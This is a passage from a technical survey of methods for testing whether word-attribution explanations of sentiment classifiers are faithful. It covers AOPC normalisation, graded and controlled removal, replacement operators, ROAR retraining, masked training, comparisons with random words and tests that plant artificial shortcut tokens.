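The two versions of occlusion differ by 50 points in the same column. The logit version uses only the logit of the true class, while the probability version uses all five logits. Correcting an error requires the true class to have the highest logit. If deleting a word raises the logit of the true class by 1 and that of the wrong prediction by 2, the logit version scores the deletion as helpful even though it makes the error worse.

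Occlusion's score of 100 is not evidence in its favour, because the test repeats the operation that produces occlusion's scores. If the test removed one word in the same way and measured the same probability, occlusion would get the best result by definition. Arras and colleagues chose it as the top of the scale for this reason, since they wanted a reference close to the best achievable result. LRP's score of 97 is more informative, because LRP scores words without deleting any.

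But occlusion is not a true upper limit once the test deletes several words. When either of two words is enough for the prediction, removing one changes nothing, so occlusion gives both a score of zero and may rank them below a word of minor importance. A method that recognised the pair could score higher. The scale also favours methods whose scores resemble occlusion's, whatever their other faults. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier critics who argue that a deletion measure is itself a kind of attribution method, so a good result may show only that two methods are similar. Occlusion's failure on the subtraction task gives some support to this objection.

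### Comparing different classifiers

Edin and colleagues replace the occlusion reference with the real limits. They search the possible deletion orders of a sentence for the highest and lowest AOPC that any ranking could achieve. These limits turn out to depend heavily on the classifier, as four small models with four inputs demonstrate. Each input is 1 if present and 0 if deleted, and each model returns 1 when all four are present:

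| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

For the two linear models, the correct attribution is the list of weights. A perfect explanation gets an AOPC of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, only because the second concentrates its weight on a single input. Interactions between inputs have an even larger effect. The worst possible ranking for the "and" model gets a higher AOPC (0.65) than the best possible ranking for the "or" model (0.60).

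Trained classifiers differ just as much in the highest AOPC they can reach. On short Yelp reviews, this maximum averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model (a variant of BERT) trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 would therefore be close to perfect for the first model and poor for the second. The spread was similar on short treebank sentences. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compare raw AOPC values across models, and they suspect that some of the conclusions are wrong.

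Their correction rescales each result by the limits for that model and sentence:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A value of 1 means no other deletion order would have scored higher. With the toy classifier, the score for the order that starts with "not" rises from 0.421 to 1, and the score for the reverse order falls from 0.347 to 0.

Finding the exact limits takes a lot of computation. A 12-word sentence has about 479 million deletion orders, but these share the same 4,096 subsets of words, so an evaluator who stores the outputs has to run the classifier only once per subset. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds up the orders one deletion at a time and keeps only the B most promising at each step. This takes about B × N² runs for a text of N words, or 2,000 for a 20-word sentence with B = 5. They found B = 5 adequate for the sentiment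 datasets, but they needed B = 1,000 for a news dataset. They advise doubling B until the limits stop changing.

The effect on SST-2 depends on the comparison. The team tested 400 sentences from the validation set, with a median length of 19 words, and compared the rankings before and after normalisation using Kendall's correlation (1 means an identical order):

| What the ranking compares | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
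|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, with the same attribution method | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| Attribution methods, on the same classifier | 0.90 | 0.92 |

A correlation of 0.43 means that more than a quarter of the pairs of classifiers swapped places. A published claim that one sentiment model has more faithful explanations than another could easily depend on the lack of normalisation. Edin and colleagues consider normalisation necessary even when comparing two copies of one architecture trained from different random starting points.

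Normalisation matters much less for choosing an attribution method for one classifier. On a single sentence, it cannot change how the methods rank, because they all have the same limits. The small changes in the second row arise because the limits vary between sentences, so rescaling changes how much each sentence counts in the average.

Normalising also doesn't make all classifiers equally easy to explain. On longer Yelp reviews, the best method reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for BERT but only 0.44 for RoBERTa, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues think the RoBERTa model may violate assumptions the attribution methods make, such as that words act independently, but they did not test this.

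### Removing words in proportion to their scores

So far the deletion test has used only the order of the words. An attribution that scores two words 0.9 and 0.1 gets the same result as one that scores them 0.51 and 0.49, although the two make quite different claims. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, therefore remove part of every word, in proportion to its score. For a word with embedding x_i and a score a_i between 0 and 1, they use:

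x_i′ = x_i ⊙ e_i

Here e_i is a random list of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists coordinate by coordinate. For comprehensiveness, each coordinate is kept with probability 1 − a_i, so a word with a score of 0.9 loses about 90% of its embedding coordinates. For sufficiency, the probability is a_i. This method doesn't require choosing a rationale length, and it removes few words completely, which Zhao and Aletras hope will keep the input closer to the classifier's training data.

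They also divide comprehensiveness by the fall in probability when the whole input is blank. This takes less computation than searching for the true limits, but it assumes that blanking everything lowers the probability the most. That assumption is false for "not dreadful", where the comprehensiveness of "not" is 0.612 and the fall for a blank input is 0.231. The normalised value is therefore 2.65, on a scale that is supposed to end at 1.

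Zhao and Aletras tested whether graded removal is an improvement by counting how often each measure gave a real attribution a better result than random scores for the same input. Their sentiment classifier was a BERT model with an average F1 score of 90.4% on the treebank, and they used five attribution methods.

| Measure | Treebank | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, whole words | 0.409 | 0.394 |
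| Comprehensiveness, graded | 0.431 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency, whole words | 0.384 | 0.349 |
| Sufficiency, graded | 0.467 | 0.462 |

Graded removal did significantly better on average, but not on the treebank, where all four values are below 0.5, so the real attribution failed to beat the random scores in most comparisons. Either the measures or the attributions are weak, and the count cannot show which because it relies on the assumption that real attributions are more faithful than random ones. Ties, which count as failures, may also contribute. The formulas record every rise in probability as a fall of zero, so two different rationales can easily get the same result.

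The graded version of sufficiency can favour an explanation over random scores when the whole-word version does not. In the form used by Zhao and Aletras, higher sufficiency is better. For a treebank sentence about looking for something hard "with which to bludgeon myself unconscious", whole-word sufficiency was 0.743 for gradient × input and 0.787 for random scores. Graded sufficiency was 0.975 for gradient × input and 0.557 for random scores.

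Graded removal has its own flaw. It can give two methods different results largely because one of them removes more text, as the toy classifier shows. The Shapley values of "not" and "dreadful" are 1 and 0. The leave-one-out scores are 3 and 2, or 1 and 0.67 after dividing by the larger one. Both methods rank "not" first, so ordinary deletion treats them alike. Suppose that graded removal deletes each whole word with a probability equal to its score. With the Shapley values, it always deletes "not" and never "dreadful", which lowers the predicted probability by 0.612. With the leave-one-out scores, it also deletes "dreadful" two times out of three, and the average fall is only 0.358.

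Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in a version of the graded test for decoder language models. They computed sufficiency on IMDB reviews with a Llama model, keeping each word with a probability equal to its score. Random scores kept about 80 words on average, while most real attribution methods kept between 8 and 21. Random scores ranked second of eight methods, with 0.132 against 0.138 for the best, apparently because so much of the review remained.

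Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all the scores to a power α, which they choose separately for each method and input so that the average score equals a fixed target π:

(1/m) Σ_i s_i^α = π

Here m is the number of tokens and s_i is the score of token i. Every method then removes or keeps the same expected share of the text. The evaluator repeats the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and reports the area under the resulting curve. It measures the effect on the output as the distance between the model's probability distributions over its whole vocabulary with and without the removal, instead of the fall in one class's probability.

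Raising the scores to the power α keeps the words in the same order but changes the gaps between their scores. With the toy classifier and a target of 0.5, the Shapley values stay at 1 and 0, and the leave-one-out scores approach 1 and 0 as α grows, so the two methods then get the same result. The correction removes the unfair difference in the amount of text, but it also removes the information that leave-one-out rated "dreadful" as important, which is the kind of information graded removal was meant to test.

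On SST-2, Huang and Chan compared the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of nine sets of scores on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Higher is better for both measures. Under sufficiency, random scores came last on both models, at 0.549 and 0.317, while the best method reached 0.594 and 0.474. Under comprehensiveness, random scores came second on one model (0.312, against 0.315 for the best method) and first on the other (0.466, against 0.458 for the runner-up). Comprehensiveness therefore did not separate real attributions from random ones on these sentences, even with the amount of text controlled.

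One possible reason is that the distance covers the whole vocabulary, so removing words at random may disturb the model's choice of next word in ways unrelated to sentiment. Huang and Chan note that real attributions beat random ones only when π is above about 0.5. They could not tell whether the model needs more context or the attributions rank the wrong words highest.

Their averages over five datasets should be read with care because they also divide by the effect of a blank input. On one model, comprehensiveness reached 2.4 on a question-answering dataset, compared with 0.3 to 0.8 on the others. The attribution method that Huang and Chan propose in the same paper has the highest average on that model. Without the question-answering dataset, it would average 0.55, slightly below the 0.57 for raw attention weights.

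### When the measures disagree

Better normalisation cannot remove every conflict between measures, because some of them measure different things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a model of four inputs that returns 20 when all of them are present. Dividing by 20 turns the outputs into probabilities. Deleting a single input lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the input. They compare three attributions on comprehensiveness, the sufficiency score and infidelity, which is the average squared error when the attribution's scores are used to predict the effect of each deletion. The rationale is always the attribution's top two inputs.

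| Attribution | Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency score (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different set of scores does best on each measure. The leave-one-out scores in the top row predict single deletions perfectly but come last on the other two measures. This is because removing either input 3 or input 4 lowers the model's output by at most 2, but removing both lowers it by 19. Occlusion can therefore come last in a deletion test that removes two words at a time, which is another reason not to treat it as the top of the scale. The example does not depend on anything like negation, since adding an input never lowers this model's output.

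Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are not measurement errors, because a rationale can be interpreted in different ways. It can mean that the prediction depends on the selected words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that those words are enough to produce the prediction, which sufficiency tests. A list of scores can also be read as a set of predictions about the effect of each deletion, which infidelity tests. They analyse eight published measures in this way and find that the measures differ in which altered inputs they compare, what they count as a good response from the model, and how they combine the results. They conclude that evaluators have to justify these choices by the purpose of the explanation, because requiring explanations to be faithful doesn't settle them.

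A developer who plans to remove a suspicious phrase from a film-review classifier's training data wants to know whether predictions depend on it, so comprehensiveness is the natural measure. But if the classifier has a second shortcut to the same label, comprehensiveness will be low even though the phrase is a real problem, so the developer should also check the sufficiency score. Someone who wants to show users a short extract that supports the label needs a low sufficiency score, and it matters little whether the rest of the review would have led to the same prediction.

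The proof shows that reversals can happen but not how often, and Shanklin and colleagues ran no experiments on text. But Huang and Chan's SST-2 results include a clear case, with random scores ranking first on comprehensiveness and last on sufficiency for the same model. In Zhao and Aletras's experiments, the attribution method DeepLIFT beat random scores more often than the other four methods did under graded comprehensiveness (0.561), but ranked second from last under the whole-word version (0.372). Someone who chose the measure after seeing these numbers could have presented DeepLIFT as one of the best methods or one of the worst.

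## Choosing the replacement text and the random comparison

A review with several words missing is unlike the text the classifier was trained on. When the predicted probability falls, the cause may be the damage to the sentence rather than the loss of evidence, and the cause cannot be identified from the fall alone.

In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) describe a classifier that assigned "It's also, clearly, great fun" a probability of 0.979. When they replaced the second comma with a padding token, the probability fell to 0.890, which would give the comma an importance score of 0.089. When they replaced it with the word "a" instead, the probability was 0.977. The comma seems to matter very little, and the padding token probably caused most of the first drop.

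The damage depends heavily on how many words are deleted. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) trained a BERT classifier on SST-2 that classified 87.8% of whole treebank sentences correctly. Deleting one word lowered its accuracy by 3.5 points, and deleting about half of the words lowered it by 16.4. Some of that drop comes from losing real evidence. Still, deletion damages a leave-one-out score much less than a sufficiency score, which may be computed on a sentence with 80% of its words removed. Classifiers trained on the GLUE copy may also handle deletion better than most, because they were trained on thousands of short phrases, though few of those phrases had words missing from the middle.

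Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that damaging the input does not make the measured fall wrong, because for a given trained classifier, replacing the words is clearly what caused it. Training on such inputs would produce a different classifier. They object to these replacements because people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from its data. If the training data contained no mask tokens, the classifier's response to a mask token depends largely on the random starting values and the training settings, and so does any score that uses that response.

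Suppose two copies of a classifier, trained from different starting values, both give the one-word review "dreadful" a probability of 0.95 for "negative". One copy gives a lone mask token 0.5 and the other gives it 0.9. Leave-one-out scores "dreadful" at 0.45 in the first copy and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

How much this matters depends on what the score is used to claim. A deletion score of 0.45 correctly measures the effect of deleting the word, but it is misleading if a reader takes it for the weight the classifier learned to give that word.

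### The replacement operators

Evaluators have at least six ways to take a word out, and each has its own side effects:

| Replacement operator | What the classifier receives | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The remaining words, closed up | The text is shorter and often ungrammatical, and words change position |
| Zero vector | A row of zeros instead of the word's embedding | The zeros correspond to no word |
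| Mask or unknown token | A special token in the word's place | The token may never occur in the classifier's training data |
| Attention masking | The sentence with some tokens hidden from the rest | It works only in transformers and leaves gaps between positions |
| Sampling from a language model | Plausible substitute words | The model may restore the original word or add new sentiment, and it is slow |
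| Words from other reviews | Real words in no sensible order | The text is ungrammatical, and the new words may carry sentiment |

Hase and colleagues compared the first five operators. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SST-2, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and measured accuracy. Every operator removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the operator. They treated higher accuracy as a sign that the altered text was more like the classifier's training data.

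Attention masking and the mask token did best. For BERT, accuracy was up to 10.5 points lower with the zero vector than with the mask token. For RoBERTa, deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than attention masking. Surprisingly, sampling from a language model, the only method designed to produce natural text, was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method.

That last result is weaker than it looks. Sampled words can bring in sentiment of their own, which lowers accuracy even if the text is perfectly natural. The comparison was also uneven. For the other operators, the team removed words from each sentence in ten random ways and took the majority prediction, but sampling was so slow that they used only one version per sentence. Ten versions that each keep 20% of the words together show the classifier most of the sentence.

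### Filling the gap with a language model

The method that Kim and colleagues proposed, input marginalisation, uses BERT's ability to guess a missing word. Instead of blanking out word i, it averages the classifier's output over the words that could stand there:

p_c(x without word i) = Σ_w q(w) × p_c(x with w in place of word i)

Here q(w) is the probability that BERT gives to word w in the gap. The original word's score is the log-odds, log₂(p / (1 − p)), of the full sentence minus the log-odds of this average. To save time, the team left out every candidate with a probability below 0.00001.

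The test replaced up to 20% of the words, highest scores first, with words sampled from BERT. It measured the area under the resulting probability curve, so lower is better. Over 700 SST-2 sentences, input marginalisation reached 0.497, compared with 0.517 for scores based on the unknown token and 0.528 for those based on the padding token.

Pham and colleagues reproduced this advantage and then showed that it came from the test. BERT supplied the replacement words both when the method computed its scores and when the test checked them. They added plain leave-one-out, with real deletion, and ran two versions of the test on SST-2:

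| Replacement used for the scores | Test deletes words | Test replaces words using BERT |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's candidates (input marginalisation) | 0.473 | **0.492** |
| Padding token | 0.437 | 0.497 |
| Unknown token | 0.446 | 0.505 |
| Deletion | **0.424** | 0.507 |

Lower is better in both columns. In each column, the method that uses the same operator as the test scores best, and it scores worst in the other column. Occlusion had the same advantage in the tests by Arras and colleagues. Because of this advantage, a comparison of attribution methods under a single operator is partly a comparison of operators.

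Input marginalisation also gives scores near zero to words that BERT can easily predict from context, and no test design can fix this. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979, so the average over possible words comes almost entirely from the original sentence. Suppose the classifier's probability is 0.9 with "stepping" and would fall to 0.1 with any other word. The average is 0.979 × 0.9 + 0.021 × 0.1 = 0.883, a fall of only 0.017, even though the prediction depends completely on that word. When Pham and colleagues replaced the weights of the classifier's last layer with random numbers, three times, such predictable words kept scores near zero. BERT guesses the missing word correctly about half of the time on the treebank, so this affects a large share of the scores.

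Natural substitutes helped when many words were missing at once. LIME normally masks about half of the sentence in each sample, and a version that filled the gaps with BERT did slightly but consistently better than ordinary LIME in tests that retrain the classifier. For single words, Pham and colleagues found no evidence that natural substitutes, which take more computation, work better than deletion.

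### Retraining the classifier

An evaluator can train a new classifier on the damaged text so that such text is familiar to it. Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced this procedure, called ROAR (remove and retrain), for images in 2019. For text, the evaluator computes an attribution for every training and test sentence, removes the top 10% of words from each, trains a new classifier on what remains and measures its accuracy. The evaluator repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on, then runs the whole series again, removing random words instead. If the words with the highest attributions are the informative ones, accuracy should fall faster than in the random series.

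Pham and colleagues ran ROAR on SST-2 with five classifiers per setting. With all words present, mean accuracy was 92.6%:

| Words removed | Deletion scores | Input marginalisation | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.6% | 76.2% | 89.2% |
| 20% | 68.9% | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| 30% | 67.9% | 66.5% | 85.6% |

Both kinds of scores beat random removal by a wide margin, which is reassuring after the deletion tests in which random scores did best. The difference between the two methods is statistically significant only at 10%, where deletion does better.

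ROAR can give a faithful attribution a poor result when a review expresses the same sentiment more than once. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, use the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." A classifier may rely on "great" and not "liked", in which case a faithful attribution ranks only "great" at the top. Once "great" is removed, the retrained classifier learns to use "liked" and stays accurate. A poor ROAR result can therefore come from either a bad attribution or redundant text.

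Their recursive version deals with this by recomputing the attribution after each round. Once "great" is masked and the classifier retrained, a faithful attribution should rank "liked" first, and the next round removes it. On an artificial problem with four interchangeable informative inputs out of 16, recursive ROAR removed the inputs in an ideal order, while the ordinary version did not. Redundancy can still go undetected within a round, because the method removes 10% of the words at a time.

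Ten rounds with five random starts each require 50 training runs per attribution method, and every round requires new scores for the whole dataset. Because this takes so much computation, Madsen and colleagues rule out attribution methods as slow as exact Shapley values.

A more basic problem is that ROAR tests retrained classifiers instead of the one that needed explaining. It measures whether the highlighted words carry information about the label that other words don't supply, but a deployed classifier may ignore such words or rely on useless ones. Retraining can also leak the label. If the explanations target the true class and the evaluator removes the praise from every positive review, the new classifier can learn that the remaining complaints indicate a positive label.

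### Training on masked text from the start

Retraining is unnecessary if the original classifier has already learned to handle missing words. To teach it this, Hase and colleagues double each training batch by adding a copy of every input that keeps its label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. They argue that the label should stay the same even when a review has lost its only word of praise, because the classifier can detect that words are missing and should learn how likely each label is given the words that remain.

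This training lowered accuracy on SST-2 only slightly, from 92.9% to 92.4%. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, BERT classifiers trained this way retained up to 22.9 points more accuracy when words were missing, and the differences between operators almost disappeared.

The team then compared ways of finding rationales on ordinary classifiers and on these masked-trained ones. Some methods searched for the rationale with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness directly. Random search draws rationales at random and keeps the best. Parallel local search starts from ten random rationales and repeatedly swaps words in and out, keeping only changes that improve the result. Each method could run the classifier about 1,000 times per explanation. On SST-2, with probabilities in percentage points, the results were:

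| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, masked-trained | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, masked-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.98 | 5.92 | 52.42 | 45.75 |
| Anchors | 3.44 | 17.69 | 30.03 | 24.19 |
| Gradient-guided (Taylor) search | 0.09 | 5.02 | 45.65 | 38.91 |
| Search in LIME's order | −0.91 | 2.69 | 56.24 | 49.21 |
| Random search | −0.91 | 2.70 | 56.11 | 48.98 |
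| Parallel local search | −0.91 | 2.68 | 56.28 | 49.25 |
| Every possible rationale | −0.91 | 2.68 | 56.29 | 49.26 |

Better rationales have lower sufficiency scores and higher comprehensiveness scores. A negative sufficiency score means the classifier was more confident with the rationale alone than with the full sentence.

Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search across all six datasets. Its largest leads were 20.8 points over LIME and 17 points over random search, for comprehensiveness on BoolQ, a question-answering dataset. On SST-2, its lead over random search was at most 0.27 points. The team picked the 500 shortest test sentences so they could check every rationale, and 1,000 random draws nearly exhaust the possibilities in a sentence of about ten tokens.

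The search methods have an advantage because they optimise the same quantity used to rank them in the table. Their results show how good a rationale can get under these measures, but they aren't independent evidence that LIME picked the wrong words. Random search is also much harder to beat than a random baseline, which picks words at random without searching for a better set.

The bottom row is more informative, showing that the best possible comprehensiveness is 56.3 for the ordinary classifiers and 49.3 for the masked-trained ones. The best possible sufficiency score also gets worse. According to Hase and colleagues, unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a subset of words that pushes the probability towards 0 or 1. They warn that looking easier to explain is not a reason to prefer the ordinary classifier, since its better scores partly reflect behaviour it was not trained to have.

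In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) use a similar method and check that it worked. They leave half of each batch intact and mask the other half at rates drawn uniformly between 0% and 100%. BERT-style models are normally pre-trained with only 12% or 15% of tokens masked, and fine-tuning may erase what they learned about the mask token. To test whether masked reviews are now familiar to the model, they record the usual range of its internal values on randomly masked validation text, then use a statistical test to compare that range with the values for reviews masked according to an explanation. The test can show that a masked review is unusual, but it can't prove that one is normal.

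The check is useful because training masks random words, while an evaluation masks the words that an explanation selects. Training on real explanations would match the evaluation exactly, but Hase and colleagues estimate that it could take up to 1,000 times as many runs of the classifier. Madsen and colleagues found on 16 datasets that attribution methods that themselves mask words were consistently more faithful on classifiers trained with random masks, because the training had included masked inputs.

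Masked training is probably the best option for a team that is still building its classifier. An auditor who receives a finished classifier cannot use masked training without changing the model being audited. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, make this objection to F-Fidelity, a 2025 method that fine-tunes a model on altered inputs before testing its explanations. The result describes how faithful the explanations would be if the model could handle such inputs, but an auditor wants to know how faithful they are to the model as it is. They add that the fine-tuning takes hours for each dataset.

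### Comparing a rationale with random words

ICE (intervention-consistent explanation) leaves the model unchanged. Basu and Chakraborty test each rationale under two operators and compare it with random sets of the same number of words. The work is a preprint from March 2026. Its measure is the share of the prediction that survives when only the rationale is kept:

share retained = [ s(R) − s(∅) ] / [ s(x) − s(∅) ]

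Here s(x) is the score for the full review, s(R) is the score after an operator replaces everything except the rationale, and s(∅) is the score for an empty review. A value of 1 means the rationale preserves the whole prediction, and 0 means it does no better than an empty review.

The paper illustrates this with the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" and the rationale "gorgeous" and "seductive". The full review scores 0.78 and an empty one 0.50, a difference of 0.28. Under deletion, the model receives "gorgeous seductive" and returns 0.72, so the rationale preserves 0.22 / 0.28 = 0.79 of the difference. Infill puts words from other reviews in the gaps, so the model receives "gorgeous a seductive an" and returns 0.61, and the rationale preserves 0.11 / 0.28 = 0.39. The same two words appear to account for most of the prediction under deletion but well under half of it under infill.

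The rationale beats 92% of 50 random sets under deletion and 68% under infill, so even the score of 0.39, which looks poor, is better than most random sets achieve. The paper calls the 68% result "weakly faithful", although its scale counts anything above 60% as faithful. For a single sentence, neither result is strong evidence. The p-value is (1 + the number of random sets that do at least as well) / 51, which gives 5/51, or about 0.10, under deletion and 17/51, or 0.33, under infill. A five-word review also has only ten different pairs of words, so 50 random draws are mostly repeats.

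The main experiment covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each dataset, Basu and Chakraborty took 500 examples, used the top 20% of words as the rationale and drew 50 random sets per example. These are the average win rates on SST-2, where 50% is chance:

| Model | Attention, deletion | Attention, infill | Gradient, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 68.4% | 59.6% | 55.4% |
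| DeepSeek (7B) | 62.2% | 53.9% | 40.5% |
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | 60.6% | 52.4% | 56.0% |
| Mistral (7B) | 57.5% | 56.1% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 53.2% | 51.5% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 53.2% | 52.7% | 42.4% |
| LFM2 (2.6B) | 45.4% | 45.5% | 41.8% |

Switching to infill lowers the win rates of Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-2 by 8 to 9 points and makes little difference to the other models. For DeepSeek and GPT-2, the drop would change the paper's label from faithful to near-random. On the much longer IMDB reviews, however, most models had higher win rates under infill, and Llama 3.2 rose from 71.3% to 91.8%. Infill is therefore not always the more cautious choice.

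Under deletion, gradient scores did worse than random words on five of the seven models. In several reviews, Llama 3.1's gradient scores were highest for the opening "a" rather than for adjectives such as "gorgeous" and "heartfelt". In the four such cases that Basu and Chakraborty examined, the rationale did worse than every random set under both operators. A raw sufficiency score would not have revealed this, because it does not measure how other words would have done.

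Many of the remaining values are close to 50%. The paper's confidence intervals for other settings extend roughly 2 to 5 points in each direction, so 53% may be no better than chance. For BERT, LIME's rationales were significantly better than random in 11.4% of SST-2 sentences, and those of three other methods in none. These zeros may be misleading, because with 100 random sets the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. If the paper applied its stated correction for multiple tests to all 500 sentences, a p-value of that size is significant only when at least 50 sentences reach it. A method's rationales could then have beaten every random set in dozens of sentences without any of those results counting as significant.

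The wording of the prompt's instruction affected the win rate more than the operator did. Across five wordings of the same sentiment question, attention's win rate on GPT-2 under deletion ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%. GPT-2 classified only 52% of the reviews correctly with the prompt that gave the highest rate, so the highlighted words there preserved predictions that were barely better than chance.

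The design measures sufficiency but not comprehensiveness. Most words in a review carry little sentiment, so random sets are easy to beat, even for a rationale that misses the most important word. Averaging the attention scores over all layers may hide a layer that would do better. Agreement between two operators is encouraging, but both produce broken sentences and could mislead in the same way. Infill may also bring in sentiment from other reviews. Basu and Chakraborty filter out words that signal the label, and they estimate the chance of drawing one that the filter missed at about 0.2% on SST-2.

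The main experiment did not use mask tokens because decoder models handle them badly. On 100 SST-2 reviews, GPT-2's win rate for attention was 59.8% when words were deleted and about 13% when they were replaced with an unknown or padding token. Hase and colleagues found the reverse for BERT and RoBERTa, where the mask token was among the best operators, so the choice of operator has to suit the type of network.

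The preprint's advice for auditing a finished classifier is to use at least two operators, compare with random words under each, and treat a large gap between operators as uncertainty about the explanation. This advice seems sound even if the preprint's individual numbers change.

### Reviews from other sites

A classifier trained on the treebank may end up working on reviews from elsewhere, and then the full text is unfamiliar before anyone removes a word. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained BERT on treebank sentences and tested its explanations on the treebank, on IMDB and on reviews from Yelp. They expected faithfulness to drop on the new sites. In many cases the scores rose instead. The table gives normalised comprehensiveness, where higher is better:

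| Test reviews | Classifier's F1 | Random scores | Integrated gradients | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treebank | 90.1 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| IMDB | 84.3 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Yelp | 87.9 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

Integrated gradients scored 0.28 on IMDB, up from 0.26 on the treebank, but its lead over random shrank from 0.07 to 0.05 because random scores rose by more. Scaled attention, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, is the exception, with a lead that grew from 0.20 to 0.31. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting an attribution method on a new site only if it beats random scores there, and measuring its faithfulness by the size of that lead.

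These tests differ in text length as well as in site. Removing 20% of the words from a long IMDB review removes far more text than it does from a treebank sentence, so the evaluator cannot separate the effect of length from that of unfamiliar vocabulary. ROAR would not help, because training on the new site's reviews would remove the mismatch that the evaluator wants to study.

The comparison with random scores is just as important when an attribution method appears to do well. For a classifier trained on Yelp, integrated gradients had a normalised sufficiency (higher is better) of 0.25 on Yelp reviews and 0.41 on treebank sentences. Random scores also reached 0.41 on the treebank, so the attribution was no better there than picking words at random.

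## Planting words whose importance is known

A comparison with random words shows whether an explanation beats chance, but not how close it is to the right answer. An evaluator can create a right answer by adding artificial words to the training data and making those words determine the label. If the classifier learns to depend on them, a faithful attribution should rank them at the top. Sarpong and Commey point out that human annotators cannot supply this kind of ground truth, since the model may not rely on the words they mark.

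### The protocol

Bastings and colleagues designed their test for a developer who suspects that a classifier has learned a shortcut and wants to know which attribution method would reveal it. It has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single token that decides the label, and invent tokens for it that do not occur in the dataset.
2. Copy randomly chosen reviews, insert the tokens at random positions and give each copy the label that the shortcut dictates, even if the review's own words contradict it. Add enough copies to make the dataset 20% larger. Make a separate test set in which every review contains the shortcut.
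3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another, with the same architecture, on the original data.
4. Run both on the synthetic test set. The first should score close to 100% and the second about 50%.
5. Compute attributions for the first classifier on the synthetic test reviews.
6. Measure how near the top each method ranks the planted tokens.

The fourth step confirms that the planted tokens are the words an explanation should identify. A score near 100% means that the classifier learned the shortcut and applies it to new reviews. A score of 50% for the classifier trained on the original data means that the ordinary words in those reviews don't help to predict the label. In the experiments, the classifiers trained on mixed data always scored at least 99.7% on a synthetic test set, and those trained on the original data all scored 50%. Planting the shortcuts lowered accuracy on ordinary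 treebank sentences by an average of only 0.6 points, so the classifiers could still judge sentiment.

The protocol has two measures. For a review with k planted tokens, precision at k is:

precision at k = (planted tokens among the k highest-scored tokens) / k

Mean rank is how far down the ranking a reader has to go to find all the planted tokens. Precision and mean rank are both averaged over the test reviews. If a review has two planted tokens and a method ranks them first and ninth, the method's precision on that review is 0.5 and its rank is 9. A perfect method has a precision of 1 and a mean rank of k.

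### Results for three shortcuts

The simplest shortcut is a single token: #0 marks a negative review and #1 a positive one. In the token-in-context version, #0 and #1 determine the label only if a third artificial token also appears in the review. In the ordered-pair version, both #0 and #1 appear, and the label is negative if #0 comes first and positive if #1 does. For the two-token shortcuts, the team also inserted one of the tokens into some original reviews without changing the label, so that the classifier would see the token where it didn't indicate the label.

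These versions imitate shortcuts in real data, such as a numeric rating in an IMDB review, where "3" means little without "out of 10" after it. The table gives precision on SST-2, with mean rank in brackets:

| Classifier and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient L2 norm | 0.99 (1) | 0.99 (2) | 1.00 (2) |
| BERT, LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 (1) | 0.88 (7) | 0.77 (5) |
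| BERT, integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 (2) | 0.58 (13) | 0.71 (6) |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.29 (17) | 0.58 (17) | 0.31 (24) |
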